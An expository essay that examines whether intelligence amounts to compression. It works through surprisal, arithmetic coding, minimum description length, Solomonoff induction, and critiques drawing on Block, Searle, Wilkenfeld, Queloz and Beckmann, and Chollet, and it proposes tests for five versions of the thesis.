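# Is Compression Enough for Intelligence? How to Test Whether It Explains Flexible Reasoning over Meaning

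## What it means to say that intelligence is compression

The compression thesis is the view that intelligence consists, wholly or largely, in finding short descriptions of data. Compression here means what it does in computing, where one program turns a file into a smaller one and a second program restores the original exactly. A file will shrink only if it contains some regularity, such as a recurring phrase or a column of figures that follows a formula. Proponents think that learning is mostly a matter of finding such regularities, in sights and conversations as much as in files. The idea goes back to the 1960s, long before anyone could test it on a machine that handles ordinary language.

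Language models have given the thesis that intelligence is compression practical importance. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first pretrain it by running it over large amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, so that the pieces that did come next get higher probabilities. The training loss they minimise is a codelength, the number of bits needed to write the text down exactly in a given code. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) therefore describe the standard training recipe as a "maximum-compression objective" in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. If the thesis is right, the recipe works because it optimises, more or less by accident, for what intelligence consists of. If the thesis is wrong or only partly right, the models' abilities need some further explanation, and a low training loss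 is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

### From probabilities to bits

Surprisal connects prediction to compression. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. At 1/4 it is 2 bits, at 1/8 it is 3, and for an event the model treated as certain it is 0. Suppose a model gives the three symbols of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The message then takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The average, 2 bits per symbol, is the model's predictive loss on that message, also called cross-entropy. Pretraining lowers this average, as Greene (2026) sets out in a short derivation in *Compression and Intelligence*.

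Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, produces an actual six-bit file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. If the first symbol's share is the upper half, the encoder keeps that half and divides it among the possible second symbols. The second symbol has probability 1/4, and if its share is the lowest quarter, the interval shrinks to the stretch from 1/2 to 5/8. The third symbol has probability 1/8. If its share is the top eighth of what is left, the final interval runs from 39/64 to 40/64. Every number in that interval begins 0.100111 in binary, and no number outside it does, so the encoder sends the digits 100111. The decoder uses the same model to make the same divisions and identifies each symbol by checking which share contains the number.

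The example needs no rounding because its probabilities are powers of two. Usually the last interval does not line up with binary fractions, and rounding adds at most 2 bits to the whole message. The rest of the file's length depends on the model. A model that gave each of the three symbols a probability of 1/2 would have left a wider interval and produced a 3-bit file, while one that gave each a probability of 1/8 would have needed 9 bits. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that no code can, on average, use fewer bits than the entropy of the source, which is the average surprisal under the true probabilities. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the average length is the entropy plus a penalty for the errors, and a better model can reduce only the penalty.

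Conversely, we can use a compressor to make predictions by treating a compressed length of L bits as a probability of 2 to the power −L. To predict the next letter of a text, we append each candidate letter separately, compress the result, and compare the lengths. If adding "e" lengthens the compressed file by 2 bits and adding "q" lengthens it by 9, then "e" is 2 to the power 7, or 128, times as probable. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an everyday file compressor, to generate new data this way.

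Researchers often write as if prediction and compression were the same thing. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) worked out how far this is true for programs that have to finish in a reasonable time. Any efficient predictor can be turned into an efficient compressor that is worse by at most 2 bits, because of rounding. An efficient compressor can be turned into a predictor if it preserves order, meaning that files sorted alphabetically before compression remain sorted after it. All texts with the same opening then have codes in one unbroken range. A quick search finds the two ends of the range, and its width gives the probability of that opening. Arithmetic coding preserves order, but many compressors do not. For those, the equivalence fails if there are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert (one-way functions), as most cryptographers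 believe there are.

A model that predicts well also compresses well, and language models rely on this direction. The converse needs more care than it usually gets, because a method that compresses well may not predict well. Imagine strings that consist of a long scrambled part followed by the short random key from which a known formula generates it. A compressor that can look at the whole string stores only the key. A predictor works from left to right, so it reaches the scrambled part before the key. If nobody can run the formula backwards, the predictor can do no better on that part than on coin tosses, and each digit takes a full bit to encode.

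### The shortest program and the best two-part description

Surprisal gives a description length relative to some model. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest description possible with any model, defined as the shortest program that outputs a given string on a chosen universal computer. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones but no other pattern, so it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits. The digits of π look as random as the second string, but their complexity is low, like the first string's, because a short program can generate any number of them.

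Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of a string's shortest program by at most a constant, however long the string is. For short strings, though, that constant can dominate the total. A more serious problem is that no program can find the shortest program for every string, so practical methods can only approximate Kolmogorov complexity from above.

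Statisticians use an approximation called the minimum description length principle (MDL). They fix a family of models in advance and choose the model M that minimizes L(M) + L(D|M). L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data D once the model is known, which is the data's total surprisal under the model.

A string of 1,000 binary digits, 900 of them zeros in no particular order, takes 1,000 bits to write out. A model that gives zero a probability of 0.9 needs 0.152 bits for each 0 and 3.32 bits for each 1, or about 469 bits for the data. The recipient also needs the figure 0.9. A thousand digits are enough to distinguish only about 32 values of a frequency (the square root of 1,000), and specifying one of 32 values takes 5 bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives the general code length for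 such a parameter as half the logarithm of the number of observations, up to a constant. The total is about 474 bits, less than half the original. A model that simply lists the 1,000 digits predicts them perfectly, so L(D|M) is zero, but L(M) is 1,000 bits, so memorising the data does not compress it.

Predictive loss covers only the second of the two terms. It leaves out the bits in the model's weights, which can be enormous. The smallest model in Greene's experiments has 600 million weights at one byte each, while the texts it compressed were about a megabyte. Whether and how to count the weights affects almost every argument about what a low loss means.

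### Who has held the thesis

According to Grünwald, Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that the ultimate model of a sequence of data is the shortest program that prints it. He used this idea to build a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, which combines the forecasts of all programs and gives shorter programs more weight. He also proved a theorem about how few errors the method makes. Jorma Rissanen named MDL in 1978 in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. MDL was a proposal about statistical inference, and by itself it doesn't commit anyone to a view of the mind.

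Others took the further step. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who had independently arrived at Kolmogorov complexity in the 1960s, wrote in 2006 that "comprehension is compression". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, take this slogan as the purest statement of the identity claim. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, argued that "whatever you can predict you can compress", because you don't need to store it separately. Schmidhuber also used compression to explain curiosity, arguing that an agent seeks out data in which it is still finding new regularities and that its reward is the improvement in compression.

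Marcus Hutter funds the Hutter Prize, which opened in August 2006 and pays people who losslessly compress an extract of Wikipedia into a smaller file than the previous winner's, counting the size of the decompressor. Bowery (2006), in *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, announced it as an objective measure of machine intelligence. The contest's own page, Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, more cautiously describes compression and intelligence as "closely related" and explains the appeal of the idea: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." The accompanying list of questions and answers, Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, informally describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and builds it from compression and the maximisation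 of utility. Compression supplies the predictions, and a theory of decisions is needed to determine how to act on them. On this definition, a perfect compressor with no goals would not be intelligent, or at least not fully.

The version that has mattered most for language models comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. He explained it to Jensen Huang of Nvidia in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 was released (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, transcript edited by Thompson, 2023). On this view, text is "a projection of the world". People wrote it because things happened to them and because they wanted and believed things, and a network that has to predict it very accurately will end up representing the process that produced it. Sutskever's example is a detective novel in which, on the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit.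 A reader who knows only grammar can predict that the next word is "a person's name", and counting who appears most often will help a little, but predicting the right name confidently seems to require having followed the plot.

The example is a good one, but a little arithmetic exposes a weak point. With ten equally likely suspects, encoding the murderer's name takes 3.3 bits for a reader with no idea who did it and almost none for a reader who has solved the case. Greene measured about 0.6 bits per byte for a fairly large model on recent news articles. At that rate a half-megabyte novel takes around 300,000 bits, so solving the murder saves about one part in 90,000. A network can improve its average far more than that through better spelling, idiom and punctuation. This does not refute Sutskever, who claimed only that understanding comes when prediction has become extremely good. But a drop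 in loss alone does not show which regularities the network has learned. Sutskever was guarded about reasoning in the same conversation, remarking that it was not yet at the level of the models' other capabilities.

Later in 2023, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Sutskever gave a more formal argument for why predicting ordinary text should help with other tasks. *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization*, a set of published notes on the talk, explains the argument. Let X be a large body of raw text and Y the data for some task. A good compressor should need fewer bits for X and Y together than for the two separately, because it can use patterns in X to shorten Y. The saving measures what the two have in common. If they have nothing in common, there is no saving, and no method could have used X to help with the task. Sutskever conceded that the comparison between neural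 networks and an ideal compressor fails for the search, because the ideal compressor tries every program, while training makes small adjustments to a single network and its outcome depends on the order of the data.

### What a defender of the thesis has to explain

Compression is widely accepted as an explanation for some abilities, but flexible abilities are harder for it to explain. People form concepts, so a child who has met a few dogs can recognise the next one. They also see relations between things, even things that look nothing alike, and apply both concepts and relations to new situations. Queloz and Beckmann compare a driver who knows the rule "if the gauge is in the red, pull over" with a mechanic who understands how the radiator, coolant and thermostat depend on one another. The two may give the same answer on an ordinary day, but only the mechanic can say what would happen if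 someone changed a part.

Each ability has a natural compressionist account. Once an observer has classed an animal as a dog, its barking and its four legs carry little surprisal, so the concept saves more bits than it takes to encode. A relation that holds across many pairs of things needs stating only once. But a great deal of compression involves no such ability. Queloz and Beckmann point out that Johannes Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into three laws, and that a clever stenographer could have compressed the same records by abbreviating recurring words. The stenographer's method would transfer to other texts in the same notation, but it would never predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann infer that every compression exploits some structure, and that we should ask whether that structure belongs to the planets or to the way Brahe recorded them.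 They treat compression as something that understanding makes possible, but do not equate the two.

The same mixture appears within a single paragraph of prose. The Hutter Prize's questions and answers include a passage about markup languages with twelve words missing. A solver can fill some gaps by matching strings, since "HTML" and "XML" have already appeared before the word "documents". To fill another gap with "two", the solver has to count the items in the list that follows. Both kinds of guess save bits, and we can't tell from the file size which kind saved them.

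Retrieval means answering by recalling a stored answer or a close match to a stored case, while abstract reasoning means answering by applying a rule or relation that holds for any particular items. Suppose Ruth is the daughter of Tom's mother's brother, and two people are asked what she is to Tom. One might remember reading that a mother's brother's daughter is a cousin. The other might reason that Tom's mother and Ruth's father are siblings, and that the children of siblings are cousins. Both would say "cousin". Now suppose Tom's language has no general word for cousins, but has the word "dax" for a child of a mother's brother and "wug" for a child of a mother's sister. The second person can work out that Ruth is Tom's dax, but the first, who has only the stored phrase to go on, still says "cousin".

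Codelength bears on whether a learner should memorise a list of answers or learn rules, though it does not settle the matter. A family of 100 people has 9,900 ordered pairs, and with sixteen kinship words, a full list of who is what to whom takes 4 bits a pair, or 39,600 bits. Recording everyone's parents takes about 1,400 bits, and defining the kinship words might take another 600, so the rules need only about 2,000 bits to cover the whole family. For fewer than about 500 questions, the list is shorter, and a learner that minimised total description length would be right to memorise. But a list doesn't help with pairs it lacks, so a learner that relies on one incurs extra surprisal whenever it meets a new pair. A supporter of the thesis can fairly say that this pushes the learner towards the rules. The strength of that push depends on how often the training text contains a kinship question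 whose answer has not already appeared in it.

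## Stating the claim so that evidence can count for or against it

Suppose a language model with a very low predictive loss gets the last question wrong and says that Ruth is Tom's cousin, although Tom's language has no word for "cousin". Anyone who holds that intelligence simply is compression has to explain this error, but not someone who holds only that a perfect compressor would be intelligent, because no language model compresses perfectly. The slogan covers both views and at least three others, and people can easily switch between them in the middle of an argument.

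### Five claims under one slogan

The boldest claim is that intelligence and compression are the same thing, as in Chaitin's dictum. If so, ranking systems by how well they compress would also rank them by intelligence. Two systems that ranked in opposite orders would count against the claim, for example if one needed fewer bits for every kind of data anybody tried but the other coped much better with unfamiliar problems. The fact that a zip program can shrink a novel without understanding it is weaker evidence against the claim than people tend to think. Zip needs several times as many bits for English text as a good language model does, so a defender of the claim can reply that it has correspondingly little intelligence.

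A weaker claim is that intelligence requires compression, though it may require other things too. A counterexample would be a machine that handled a wide range of new problems but took as many bits to describe as a list of all the answers it could give. Size alone doesn't make a machine a counterexample. A network with a trillion weights may still be a drastic compression of such a list, because listing every message it can sensibly answer, with the answers, would take far more bits.

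Ideal sufficiency is the claim that perfect compression would be enough for intelligence. Mahoney (1999) argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that optimal text compression is a harder problem than Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A program that knew the exact probability of every human reply could draw its own replies from those probabilities, and the judge could do no better than guess. Mahoney points out that the machine can win without this exact knowledge, so long as its answers surprise the judge less than the person's do. Existing systems don't compress perfectly, so their mistakes don't count against ideal sufficiency. A better test would be a small artificial world whose true probabilities the experimenters know. If a predictor reached the lowest possible loss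 there and still lacked something we regard as part of intelligence, that would count against the claim. The obvious candidate is the ability to act, which is why Hutter's ideal agent has a planner as well as a predictor.

For language models, the claim that matters most is practical sufficiency, which says that flexible reasoning will follow if developers keep lowering the predictive loss by the means now available. It would count against this claim if two models with the same loss on the same text had very different success on new problems, or if an ability did not improve while the loss fell a long way. A single failure would not count against it, because a supporter can answer that the loss is still too high. But if that answer is always available, the claim has no content, so a supporter ought to name in advance a loss at which the ability should appear. Developers now train their strongest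 models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, so these models' abilities are poor evidence that a low loss was enough.

The last claim is only that systems which compress better tend to be more able. Finding no such correlation in a large and varied sample would count against it, but a single exception would not. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that compression produces the ability, because a bigger model trained on more text will usually improve at both.

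Identity implies both necessity and ideal sufficiency, so refuting either one refutes identity. But necessity and ideal sufficiency together do not imply identity. Most of the measurements anyone can make concern practical sufficiency and correlation, and a good result on either is not an argument for identity.

### The lookup table and the Chinese room

The identity and necessity claims are partly about concepts, and philosophers test such claims with imaginary cases. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some fixed length. At each turn it looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block thought this machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, even though it would converse as well as a person.

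People who agree with Block that the table is not intelligent can use it to argue for compression. It contains all the right answers but captures no regularity in them, so compression looks like what it lacks. People who think good conversation is enough for intelligence will call the table intelligent, and for them it refutes the claim that compression is necessary. No experiment can settle this, because nobody could build the table. Suppose the judge types 5,000 characters in an hour. At the 0.6 bits per character that a fairly large language model needs for news text, that makes 3,000 bits, or about 10^903 plausible scripts for the judge's side alone. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Any physically possible system that can hold such a conversation must therefore be far smaller than the table, so the claim that compression is necessary is almost trivially true for open-ended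 conversation.

How the table was filled also matters. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues for ground rules, including that the table must be exhaustive rather than a vaguely imagined set of tricks, and that no sentient beings may have filled it by acting out the replies. If people had done so, a critic could credit the intelligence to them. If a short program filled the table instead, the table's Kolmogorov complexity is low, because that program, plus a few lines that run it through every possible conversation, is a short description of the table. By that measure, the table is about as compressed as the program. The claim that compression is necessary for intelligence therefore excludes the table only if "compression" refers to the representation a system stores and uses, not the shortest description that exists in principle.

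John Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment (1980) to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, uses an English rulebook to match the symbols that come through the door, and passes back answers that Chinese readers find fluent. In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) replied that the Turing Test should also require the machine to hold a compressed representation of the subject it talks about. Behaviour alone cannot show that a machine has such a representation. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) count such "compression-enhanced Turing tests" among the precursors of their own test, which scores an agent on its performance in many environments.

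The extra requirement of compactness rules out a rulebook that is really a giant table, but it doesn't answer Searle, who could make the rulebook as compact as anyone likes and point out that the person inside still knows no Chinese. It also adds little when the test is an hour of free conversation, since any rulebook that fits in a room already meets it. The requirement matters more in small domains, where a table is possible, so Van Emden and Vellino move the argument to chess endgames in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. A king and a rook against a lone king can stand on the board in at most 249,984 ways (64 × 63 × 62), so a computer can easily store the best move for each. A chess primer teaches the winning method in a page or two. The table and the method both win every game that can be won, so we can tell them apart only by looking at what each stores.

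The chess case also shows why "shorter is more intelligent" needs a limit on computing time. The shortest program may be the rules of chess plus an exhaustive search, which no person could carry out. Van Emden and Vellino take up Donald Michie's idea of a "human window", a range of representations that require no more memory or calculation than a person can manage. The primer's method falls inside this window, while the table requires too much memory and the search too much calculation.

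A limit on program size is also only as good as the test used with it. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) reported a program that regularly scored close to 100, the human average, on IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe the programs that can do this as relatively simple and specialised, so such a program would easily meet a size limit. Sanghi and Dowe attribute the program's success to the IQ test, which needs little more than a list of questions with known answers, whereas Turing's judge can follow up on what the machine has just typed. In *Compression and intelligence*, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and Das (2011) later warned against a naive view of intelligence as compression, and asked where compression is needed and whether it must be lossless.

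### Wilkenfeld's definition

The most careful defence of something like identity comes from philosophy and concerns understanding rather than intelligence. Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (2018) that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. What counts as useful depends on the context. On this view, understanding something means having a small kernel of stored information and a process for unpacking it.

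The guiding example is a logic exam. Students who cram may memorise a 20- or 30-step derivation of De Morgan's laws, which relate "and" to "or". Their lecturer has not memorised it but can rebuild it from a few basic facts and some general know-how. Wilkenfeld also recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole soundness proof to save time in an exam, and compares this student to a logician in Searle's Chinese room. If the student had forgotten one trivial step in the middle, they could not have produced the rest. One practical way to tell a compressed proof from a stored one is therefore to remove a line and see whether the person can put it back.

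Wilkenfeld admits that not all compression adds to understanding. If a proof happens to contain a run of similar symbols, a quick rule for that run shortens what one has to memorise but adds nothing to one's understanding. Wilkenfeld answers that the definition applies to people, who can hardly ever use that sort of compression to reconstruct a proof, although a computer can. That may be fair for people, but it means that the definition can't simply be carried over to machines, where that sort of compression is the worry. Some readers suspected that usefulness was the only part of the definition that mattered. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding has to generate new things, and that once we care how much a person can generate from how little, we already care about compression. The reply is good, but it defends compression as one ingredient alongside accuracy and usefulness, which is a weaker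 claim than Chaitin's dictum.

### Compression as a by-product

Queloz and Beckmann treat compression as a result of understanding rather than an explanation of it. On their account, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes the domain less surprising, and compression follows as the model's "representational shadow".

A zip program shortens a file by exploiting repeated strings and frequent symbols, so it makes modest predictions about what comes next. Those predictions concern the surface of the text, not its subject. The same is true of a stenographer's shorthand, but not of Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move.

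Queloz and Beckmann argue against equating deep structure with structure in the world and shallow structure with structure in the notation. They use an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, the Sheffer stroke. The stroke, written ↑, is a logical connective that means "not both". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that it can replace all the other connectives. "Not A" becomes A↑A, and "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). Jean Nicod later found a single axiom, written with the stroke alone, from which the ordinary logic of propositions follows.

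In the two-part sum L(M) + L(D|M), the stroke makes the first part smaller, because the vocabulary shrinks to one connective, but the second part grows with every formula anyone writes. Not counting brackets, "A if and only if B" takes three symbols in the usual notation and 23 in the translation that Queloz and Beckmann give, though a neater one, (A↑B)↑((A↑A)↑(B↑B)), takes 11. The smaller vocabulary isn't worth the longer formulas in everyday reasoning, although the discovery that one connective is enough gives somebody studying logic itself a real insight into notation. So before comparing file sizes, anyone designing a test has to specify which domain the system should understand and what it should be able to do there.

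### How far the objection reaches

The case of Kepler and the stenographer refutes identity, at least if identity means that more compression is always more understanding of the subject. Some invented figures help show whether it also refutes the idea that compression is sufficient. Suppose each entry in Brahe's tables takes 300 bits as written, and a good shorthand reduces it to 60. About 13 of those 60 bits give the planet's position along the zodiac to the nearest thirtieth of a degree, which is one of 10,800 values. Kepler's laws, with the planet's orbit filled in, might narrow the position to four neighbouring values, which 2 bits can distinguish. The shorthand saves 240 bits per entry and the laws save another 11, so the shortest file uses both and takes 49 bits per entry.

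This objection doesn't refute ideal sufficiency. Given a long enough table, a perfect compressor would have to use the astronomy as well as the shorthand, because shorthand alone wastes 11 bits on every line. If the laws and the orbits take 2,000 bits to write down, including them saves space only after about 180 lines, and the best compression of a shorter table would leave them out. The objection is much more damaging to practical sufficiency. An imperfect compressor that had found only the shorthand would already have more than 95 per cent of the available saving, and its steadily improving figures would not show what it had missed. Only experiments can settle whether further training would save the remaining 11 bits per line, because that depends on the learner and the data.

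Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, share the worry that compression "can generate compact fictions", and try to specify when it won't. For example, a system might identify cows by the grass behind them. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.99 when cows stand on grass, encoding the label takes about 0.014 bits per picture. If the cows move to a beach and that probability drops to 0.01, each label takes 6.6 bits. Dittrich and Kinne call the growing number of extra bits an exception tax. They predict that once a system meets enough changes of scene, representing the cow itself will take fewer bits. Their proposal has the merit of being falsifiable, since the mechanism would need revising or rejecting if systems that compress efficiently for their size and computing budget were systematically no more robust when an experimenter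 changed the conditions. However, the prediction depends on the system meeting changes of scene, and a falling loss on one fixed kind of text doesn't guarantee that it has met any.

Queloz and Beckmann keep the claim that compression is necessary for understanding, but perhaps defend it in a way that makes it untestable. Some understanding, such as the practical wisdom Aristotle described, is hard to put into rules. They reply that a wise person must still have compressed past cases, since the wisdom carries over to new ones. If success in new cases is always evidence of compression, no success could ever count against the claim, so the compression has to be measured separately, in bits. They are more persuasive on why human understanding is so orderly. People have to demonstrate what they understand in order to be trusted and to teach others, and both pressures favour a few principles that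 can be stated. A system trained only for accurate prediction is under neither pressure, so a lack of neat laws inside a neural network is weak evidence that the network understands nothing.

### Chollet's rival definition

For Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone shows little, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. In outline, each task contributes

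skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks we value more. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure efficiency of this kind.

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test departs from the training. Suppose we already have the shortest program that does perfectly in training. The difficulty is the number of additional bits we need to produce the shortest program that does well enough on the test, divided by the length of that test program. If the training program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and success on the task adds nothing to the score.

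The definition uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure novelty, but Chollet denies that a learner should aim for a short program, because he thinks preparing for an uncertain future is "antagonistic to policy compression". His example has two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits them is "true if x is above zero". This rule mislabels a third point, at −0.1, which is true. A longer program that kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. In Chollet's view, a learner has to keep information that looks useless at the time, and one that only finds the simplest program for the known data can succeed only when it faces nothing new.

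A compressionist has several replies. The example depends on its third point being labelled true. If the label had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. More importantly, the example targets a compressed policy, the shortest program that would have acted correctly so far. Lossless compression of the data discards nothing, and Solomonoff induction keeps every program that fits the data in its mixture, however long. Queloz and Beckmann define the aim of learning as minimizing the bits needed for future data plus a weighted penalty for the model, and treat past data only as the best available stand-in for future data. Wilkenfeld meets the same difficulty with 22 data points that a simple curve fits roughly and a very complicated one fits better, and concedes that the complicated curve gives a better understanding of those points alone, while the simple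 one better explains their place in the wider world. These replies defend compression as a method of prediction, but a compressionist who makes them concedes that compressing the past is a means, which is awkward for anyone who holds that intelligence is identical to compression.

The two sides agree more than they seem to about fast learning. In a prequential code, sender and receiver train the same model as the data arrive, so every early mistake adds to the code's length. If each example takes one bit until the learner has caught on, a learner that needs ten examples uses 10 bits and one that needs a thousand uses 1,000. Fast learning is therefore good compression, and L(M), the bits counted for built-in knowledge, plays the role of Chollet's priors. The two sides still disagree about weighting. A code counts every bit equally, so a rule that matters for only a few rare symbols hardly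 affects the total, whereas Chollet gives weight to valuable tasks that demand something new.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it is the whole of it and finds the formal version unconvincing. Generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two Kolmogorov complexities, which vary by a constant from one programming language to another, and that constant can change the ratio greatly. Suppose the two lengths are 1 bit and 100 bits, which makes the difficulty 1/100. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, perhaps because each has to begin with the same password, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, so a task with almost no novelty is now measured as almost entirely novel. (When we compare two models by subtracting one codelength from the other, as MDL does, a constant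 of this kind cancels.) Gurevich allows that agreeing on a language with as little built in as possible would help in principle, but there would still be no program that could approximate these lengths to within a fixed margin.

Gurevich adds that Chollet proves no theorems from the formalism and that the approach doesn't depend on it. This seems right, and Chollet offers the definition as a useful tool rather than the one true account. Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for an opinion, and Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to. Compressionists should have to answer that question too. The informal idea is enough for testing. Two models with equal scores may have seen very different amounts of relevant text, and a comparison that ignores this is weak evidence of which one learns better.

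### Which test bears on which claim

| Claim | Kind of test that bears on it | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: intelligence is compression | Rank very different systems by codelength and by success on unfamiliar problems, and look for reversals | The same data for every system, and a rule for counting the model's own bits |
| Necessity: intelligence requires compression | Measure what a capable system actually stores against the list of answers it replaces | A domain small enough to write the list out, such as a chess endgame, and a limit on computing time |
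| Ideal sufficiency: perfect compression would be enough | Mathematical proof, or an artificial world with known probabilities in which a predictor reaches the lowest possible loss | The abilities that count as intelligence, including whether acting is one of them |
| Practical sufficiency: lowering the loss is enough | Train comparable models to different losses, then change familiar problems and set new ones | The loss at which the ability should appear, and no reinforcement learning |
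| Correlation: the two rise together | Compare loss with test scores across a large and varied set of models | Model size and amount of training text, so that neither can explain the whole pattern |

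## What the mathematics proves and where it stops

Ideal sufficiency, the claim that perfect compression would be enough for intelligence, is the easiest of the five claims for mathematicians to address because nobody has to build the compressor. The main theorem in its favour concerns Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs. The theorem is about binary strings, but it applies more broadly because, as Marcus Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, we can rewrite any induction problem, including classification, as continuing a sequence.

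### Solomonoff's mixture and its error bound

Imagine feeding a universal computer random binary digits from coin tosses. Now and then the digits happen to spell out a program that prints something. A particular 10-digit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and a particular 20-digit one with a probability of about one in a million. Solomonoff's mixture M gives a string s the probability that the computer's output begins with s:

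M(s) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with s

To predict the digit after s, we compare M(s0) with M(s1). If M(s1) is three times M(s0), the predicted probability of a 1 is 75 per cent.

For example, suppose a mixture contains only two sources, a fair coin with a weight of 1/2 and the source "always 1" with a weight of 1/8. At first the coin counts for four times as much. After ten 1s in a row, "always 1" still contributes 1/8, while the coin contributes 1/2 × 1/1,024, or 1/2,048. "Always 1" now counts for 256 times as much as the coin, and the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 99.8 per cent. However long the run of 1s becomes, the mixture gives the whole run a probability of at least 1/8, so the run's codelength never exceeds 3 bits.

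The full theorem rests on the same observation. Let μ be the true source of the data and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The mixture includes μ with a weight of at least 2^−K(μ), up to a constant factor. For every string s, therefore,

M(s) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(s).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's codelength for s exceeds the true source's by at most K(μ) bits, however long s is.

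Two further steps turn this into a bound on errors, as Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out. The excess codelength of a string is the sum of the excesses at its separate digits, so the expected excesses also add up to at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) × ln 2 in natural units. At each digit, the squared difference between the mixture's forecast and the true probability is at most half the expected excess in those units. The expected squared errors over an infinite sequence therefore add up to at most

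½ × ln 2 × K(μ).

For a binary source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound on the mixture's total expected squared error is about 347, up to a constant. A forecast that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 34,700, even if the sequence never ends.

If the source involves no chance, we can also limit the number of wrong guesses. The mixture guesses wrong when it gives the correct digit a probability below one half, and encoding that digit then takes more than 1 bit. The whole sequence takes at most about K bits, so if K is 1,000 bits, the mixture makes at most about 1,000 wrong guesses. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a related bound, in which the probabilities given to wrong digits add up to at most K × ln 2, here about 693. None of these bounds specifies when the errors occur, so a learner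 that sees only 1,000 digits from such a source is not guaranteed to get any of them right.

### A computable source and an uncomputable predictor

The convergence theorem assumes that some program can compute the source's probabilities. Nobody knows whether this holds for the world, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a way to avoid this assumption. If a computable predictor has weight w in a mixture, the mixture needs at most −log₂ w bits more than that predictor to encode any sequence, whatever produced it. This seems the better way to state the result, because it compares the mixture with the methods we could use and assumes nothing about nature.

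The need for unlimited computation is harder to avoid. Sterkenburg reconstructs an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor has at least 1 bit of surprisal on every digit. No computable predictor can therefore learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's mixture can do so only because it is uncomputable. A program can approximate the mixture's forecasts by running for longer and longer, but we can never tell how far off the current approximation is.

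Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) used the same construction to prove that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have complexity of at least n, up to a constant. Learning a sequence here means eventually making no more mistakes on it. A program that runs the predictor and reverses its guesses produces a sequence the predictor always gets wrong, and this program is barely longer than the predictor. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, that sequence would be among those it was supposed to learn. Legg also proved that beyond some n, probably around 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor has this ability.

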